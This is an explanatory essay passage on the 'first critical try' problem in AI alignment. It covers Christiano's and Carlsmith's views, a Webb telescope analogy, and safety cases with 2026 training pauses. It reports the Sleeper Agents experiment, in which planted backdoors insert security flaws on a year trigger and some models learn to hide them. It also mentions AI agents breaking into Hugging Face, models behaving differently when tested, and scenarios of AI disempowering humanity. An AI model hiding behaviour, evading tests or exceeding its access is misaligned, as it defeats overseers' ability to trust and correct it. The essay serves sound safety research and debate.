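The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there is a critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from weaker systems, using the ordinary methods of research and development. He thought the main difficulty was that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they continue. Builders can see that they have failed when a bridge falls down, but an AI company can carry on past a problem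 it has only seen in small models.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, shows both the value and the limits of such practice. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising when to hide it.

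Nobody had to suffer a disaster to discover that these methods can fail. Some of the same researchers later found that they could usually predict when a model was about to misbehave from a simple measurement of its internal activity. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, and a hidden aim that arose by accident might be harder to detect. Such experiments are most useful when they reveal that a method doesn't work, because a method that works on a small, artificial case may still fail on a large, natural one.

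The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the phrase itself in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He took a critical try to begin when AI systems first become able to disempower humanity if they tried, and he distinguished four ways this could happen:

- A single AI system could do it alone.
- Several systems could do it if they cooperated.
- Many systems could do it without cooperating, if they all sought power at about the same time.
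- Many systems could do it without cooperating over a much longer period.

Carlsmith thought people could plausibly prevent the first case, and should aim never to let any one system be in that position. The others are harder to avoid if companies use very capable systems throughout the economy. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, so thousands of copies don't provide thousands of independent trials. Similarly, if every building in a city has the same lock, a burglar who defeats one can open them all, whereas with different locks he opens only one building and the other owners can learn from it.

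### Choosing a blueprint

In *Control vs Selection*, AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík relates the problem to Demski's distinction between selection and control. He suggests that civilisation mostly changes by control, which means people keep adjusting what already exists, like building a house by adding one room at a time. Selection would mean considering several blueprints and building only the best. He asks whether navigating the arrival of very capable AI might require selection, which civilisation has few good ways of doing, but he presents this as a hypothesis he isn't confident about.

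A reader compared his distinction to the one in James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, between communities that develop gradually and states that impose grand plans on them. Scott describes many such plans that failed, partly because the planners ignored what local people knew. Selection works only as well as the evaluator, and a plan for a whole society is very hard to evaluate in advance. Even if AI does call for selection, people shouldn't necessarily trust whichever plan looks best before it is tried.

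### A telescope that had to work first time

Some projects succeed with no chance of a second attempt. In December 2021, NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope, which cost about $10 billion and operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut can repair it. It was too big for any rocket, so it launched folded and had to open its mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court in space. An independent review in 2018 counted 344 *single-point failures*, places where one fault could end or badly damage the mission.

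If each step in the telescope's unfolding had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the sequence would have had only a 71% chance of success. For a 99% chance, each step would have needed a failure rate of about 1 in 34,000. The telescope unfolded correctly, and it has worked better than planned in several ways.

Its builders made many mistakes before the launch, and public reports describe at least four serious ones. Technicians cleaned valves in the propulsion system with the wrong solvent. A wiring mistake sent too much voltage to some sensors. Fasteners on the sunshield's covers came loose during a test that simulated launch noise, and the sunshield tore in several places during a practice unfolding. Tom Young, who led the review, estimated that human errors of this kind had delayed the project by about 18 months and added about $600 million to its cost.

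Webb is therefore an example of moving errors to a place where people could correct them, rather than of doing without trial and error. NASA could do this because it could reproduce many of the conditions the telescope would face, such as the rocket's shaking and the vacuum and extreme cold of space. In 2017 it kept the mirror and instruments in a giant cold chamber in Houston for about 100 days.

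The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape because a ground test was wrong. One part of the device used to measure the mirror was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two cruder tests had revealed the error before launch, but the people in charge trusted the more precise device. Hubble orbited close enough to Earth for astronauts to correct the problem three years later.

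AI developers can't imitate the Webb project completely. A telescope behaves the same way in a test as in space if the conditions are the same, but a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently. Physicists also had a good theory of how metal behaves at low temperatures before NASA built Webb. Nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI system's aims change as it becomes more capable, so it is harder to know which conditions a test should reproduce.

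### Safety cases before training

Other industries deal with this kind of problem by requiring a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the system only has to be "acceptably" safe, the developer doesn't have to rule out every failure, as trial without error would require. Anthropic has written that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally set a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

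A developer can make such a case before releasing a system or before training it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) included training among the activities a safety case could cover. The idea moved beyond theory in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used smaller runs in the meantime to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

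On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a leading model. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This new complexity is also the main reason to doubt that developers can predict what a large run will do from a small one.

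The proposed measures themselves include trial and error. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how developers would use partly trained versions of a model to attack the barriers around it, then close the gaps they found. Developers would also penalise attempts to cheat during training, and an alarm could stop a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

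*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed, while a limited number of staff were using it. The company withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, and later restored limited access. It concluded that releasing systems gradually is valuable. This resembles the trial and error that Wildavsky defended, but it works only while the failures remain small enough to survive.

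By November OpenAI had extended its checks. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that it trains its leading models without live internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a training pause in September lasted 11 days and that OpenAI can now stop its research models within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a model quickly helps only if somebody notices the failure.

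Two further announcements came on 30 November. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants to block training beyond certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of development achieve what used to take twelve, so each week of delay gives safety researchers more room than it did a year ago, but they also have more to catch up with.

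In the other announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed people's abilities. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The company suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score that is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. But two models with similar scores could differ in how well they can attack a computer or deceive a person, depending on the rest of their training. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen if a developer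 broke it.

Some critics doubt that such care can be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but thinks even the industry's best practices are woefully inadequate for what companies plan to build. In an earlier post, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he wrote that OpenAI's September plan would be a great improvement if the company fully carried it out, but might still fall short. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.
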